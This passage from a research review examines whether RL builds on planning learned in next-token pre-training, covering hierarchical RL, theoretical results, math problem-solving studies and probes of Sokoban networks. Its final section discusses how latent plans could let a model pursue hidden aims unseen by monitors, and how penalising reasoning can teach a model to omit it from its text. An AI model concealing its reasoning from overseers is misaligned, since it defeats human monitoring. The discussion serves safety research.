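The most direct evidence that next-token training can leave RL something to build on comes from models that predict moves instead of words. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies such models in two settings. In one, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid had to step on coloured squares in a particular order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had a similar task but also had to control its eight joints. The researchers trained the models from scratch on recordings of expert agents, to predict each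 agent's next move and next observation. The recordings were not labelled with the agents' goals.

To predict moves well, a model has to work out where the agent is heading. Linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the residual stream, with growing confidence as the agent revealed more of its route. The researchers then froze the model and trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the residual stream e at one depth:

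e → e + Ue

Switching these matrices on in the right order let the model complete tasks that were longer than any in its training data and had subgoals in new orders. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network.

This method needed labels showing which subgoal applied at each moment. A second network, the metacontroller, learned without them. It read the frozen model's activations over a whole recording, including the part still to come, and generated a code z that determined U. A switch β, between 0 and 1, controlled when the code changed:

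new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × old z

The researchers trained the metacontroller to improve the model's predictions while limiting how much information the codes could carry. The metacontroller learned to keep the same code for many moves and to switch codes almost exactly when the agent's subgoal changed.

They applied RL only after this. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that used future information with a policy limited to past information, and trained only this policy. It could change the code only when the switch fired, so each decision covered a stretch of moves. The agent received a single reward, and only if it completed the entire sequence.

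The grid task shows why this helps. Each pre-training task had three subgoals, and the test had six. The test required five transitions between subgoals, none of which had occurred in pre-training, so a model that imitates its training data would almost never produce the whole sequence. Sampling moves from the pre-trained model succeeded about once in a million attempts, and GRPO on individual moves failed because it had too few successes to learn from. A policy that instead picks one of four subgoals six times has only 4,096 sequences to try. RL on the codes reached a high success rate in both settings, while every alternative method failed to learn within a million attempts.

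Two of those failures help to explain the success. In one, the researchers forced the metacontroller to choose a new code at every move. Its success rate started fairly high, but RL could not raise it, so the method depends on keeping a code for more than one move. In the other, they trained the metacontroller and the base model together instead of freezing a pre-trained model. The codes then mostly stopped matching the subgoals, and success stayed near zero. This suggests that ordinary next-move training had formed the subgoals that RL later used.

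In this setting, pre-training did supply something like latent plans. But GRPO started from the same pre-trained model, with the same subgoals in its activations, and could not use them. They helped only after the researchers built a way for RL to vary them directly, which ordinary RL on language models lacks.

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their tasks were tightly controlled. They built every task from a few subgoals that recur throughout the data, and ordinary text may not divide into subgoals so neatly. They suggest language-model reasoning as a next application but did not test it.

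### What theory predicts about RL after next-token training

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that pre-training data contain correct, worked-out solutions, but only rarely. Its main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. A share p of the answers in the training data are long and include the running product after each number. The rest are short and give only the final product.

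A model learns the long answers easily, because each step is a single multiplication. It can't feasibly learn to produce the product of a long list in one step, so its short answers are right only half the time. It also learns to write long and short answers in the same proportions as the data. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token. After the model has written the first number, the probabilities of its two options are

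continue = 2p / (1 + p), stop = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

The model continues only if p is above one third. Below that, it always stops early and does no better than guessing, even though it can write a correct long answer.

The simplest form of RL that they study trains the model only on its own correct answers. All the long answers survive this filter, but only half of the short ones do, so after each round

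new p = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from 1%, the share of long answers rises to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and then 39%, so six rounds are enough to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model whose reward checks every written step. The method stays efficient unless long answers become exponentially rarer as the list grows.

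Small transformers behaved similarly. With 50 numbers and long answers in a quarter of the training examples, a model was still guessing after about ten million examples. RL then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%. In multiplication of large numbers, RL raised accuracy from almost zero to 100% when as few as a tenth of the training examples showed the working. At that proportion, RL failed on seven-digit numbers because pre-training had not taught the model the long method.

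The model could already multiply in some of its samples before RL, but anyone who looked only at its most probable answers would conclude that RL had created the ability. RL amplified the model's tendency to write out its steps, rather than latent plans, because answers without written steps were usually wrong.

A second theory gives exploration a larger role. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, treat planning as finding a path through a network of states. In a puzzle with coloured blocks, for example, each state is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move. They assume that the model's next prediction depends only on the current state and the target. Under that assumption, they prove that fine-tuning on example paths leads the model to copy frequencies:

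probability of next state k = (times k came next) / (times the current state appeared with this target)

This rule does not combine separate examples, so a model trained on paths from A to B and from B to C will not necessarily produce a path from A to C.

With a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, RL has the same loss as fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just written. These sometimes include paths missing from the original examples, which the model found by chance. In experiments with a one-layer transformer, more fine-tuning on the original examples lowered accuracy on new pairs of start and target states, while RL raised it.

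RL also kept narrowing the model's answers after the model had solved every training problem. Eventually the model wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Penalising departures from the starting model preserved variety but limited accuracy. Q-learning, an alternative that estimates the value of each possible move, preserved variety when the researchers rewarded the right behaviour at each step, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when they rewarded only complete paths.

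In both theories, RL works only if the model can already sample correct answers, as was also the case in Qu's experiments with digits. But Wang and colleagues show that those samples can include routes missing from the earlier training data, so better planning after RL didn't necessarily come from pre-training. We can learn little from their theory about stored plans, because a model that bases each prediction only on the current state and the target doesn't use a route it chose earlier.

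### Better plans or fewer mistakes?

If RL mainly drew out planning, trained models should choose better approaches to problems. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, before and after GRPO on mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini reduce each reference solution to its essential steps, usually three or four. It then graded 64 answers to each test problem in two ways:

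plan grade = share of answers that include all the essential steps

execution grade = share of those answers that carry out the steps correctly

Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Larger models were much better at carrying out the plan, and RL improved execution at every size while affecting planning less. RL reduced elementary errors in mathematics and logic, but not mistakes about high-school mathematics. It also made the models less sensitive to the sampling temperature, so they kept giving correct answers at temperatures that had previously caused errors.

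RL did little for problems the models had never solved. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two new problems in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues attribute this to weak planning. That seems at odds with their finding that even a tiny model can plan most of the test problems. Both could be true if the models have no plan for the unsolved problems, but average grades can't show whether they do.

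In this study, the grader also identifies the plan from a finished solution. A model that chose each step only when it reached it could score perfectly, and one that used a valid alternative method might fail. The results therefore don't measure latent planning. They do suggest that models already learn suitable approaches to school-level problems during pre-training and instruction tuning, and that RL mainly reduces mistakes in carrying them out.

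Qin and colleagues found that RL could achieve more in an artificial task where a model had to infer a series of actions from indirect clues and then apply them. The model solved more new problems after RL when the researchers removed misleading context or reduced the number of possible actions. Quadrupling the RL training data also helped considerably. These results agree with other evidence that RL can teach new combinations if practice on some problems carries over to others. They also note that larger models might behave differently from the small ones they tested.

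### Planning learned without any text

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one move to the next. It learned the game entirely through RL, without pre-training on text or recordings of play, and had no built-in way of predicting the consequences of a move.

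The researchers trained probes on the part of the network's state that corresponds to each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revised some that turned out to be blocked.

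To test whether the routes controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They added vectors from the probes to make the network plan the long path, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size:

| Layer changed | Player takes long path | With random vectors | Box takes long path | With random vectors |
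|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans developed during RL. Across 50 checkpoints from early training, the better probes could read the plans, the more extra levels the network solved when given five steps to compute before moving.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design. Probes could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network also learned to walk in circles at times before an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours, which suggests that they gave it time to compute.

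The two studies differ on whether the network compares alternatives. Bush and colleagues see signs that it evaluates its plans, while the 2024 study found no representation of how good each plan was and suggests, with low confidence, that the network does not search in that sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that may explain both findings. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a planned route and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it. The network can therefore drop a bad plan without comparing its score with another plan's.

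These results show that RL can create latent planning, including planning backward from a goal, where pre-training supplied none. But Sokoban suits RL much better than most language tasks do. In the 2024 study, the network earned a reward for every box it placed, so it could learn from partial success. Kobayashi and colleagues gave no partial rewards, and they judged that RL from scratch had practically no chance of succeeding on their tasks. The Sokoban network's internal state also mirrors the layout of the board, which makes routes easy to store. A language model can write a plan in its answer and read it back, which the Sokoban network cannot do.

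### Plans that never appear in the written reasoning

Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model pursue hidden aims without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. RL might make this worse, because a reward for the final answer reinforces any computation that makes a rewarded answer more likely, whether or not the model writes the computation down.

In the multiplication tasks above, RL led models to write more, because writing the steps was the only reliable way to get the answer. In the Sokoban network, which could not write, RL produced an internal plan. RL may therefore be unlikely to make a language model hide a long calculation, but it could still strengthen a plan simple enough to work without being written out. Developers can also encourage concealment by using RL to penalise objectionable reasoning, because a model may learn to leave that reasoning out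 of its text while behaving the same way.

Nobody appears to have measured directly whether RL on outcomes strengthens unwritten plans in language models. Xu and colleagues avoided RL when they tested how many steps models can plan without writing, because RL usually lets a model write out its reasoning. The limit they found, a few steps, therefore applies to models that learned from correct answers through next-token prediction, and RL might produce a different limit.

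Researchers have instead studied monitorability, which is how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces tests of how monitorability changes with RL, the scale of pre-training and the amount of computation a model uses to answer. The paper behind these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes monitoring as effective at detecting misbehaviour in current models, but warns that it may not remain so if training methods, data or scale change.

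*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested earlier reports that monitorability improves by itself early in RL. The improvement occurred only with some training data, and diverse data and instruction-following examples were critical to it. Better performance on reasoning problems did not imply more transparent reasoning. The paper attributes the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied answers and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to the model relying more heavily on what it had written. Written reasoning can therefore become more informative to a monitor without having more influence on the answer, so the model could still have a plan that the text doesn't mention.

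Kobayashi and colleagues propose applying RL to internal codes in language models, which would move some of a model's main decisions out of the text. They suggest that networks like their metacontroller could help people find interpretable ways to steer a model over an extended period. In their experiments, individual codes corresponded to instructions such as going to the blue square, but the researchers have not shown that this would hold in a language model.
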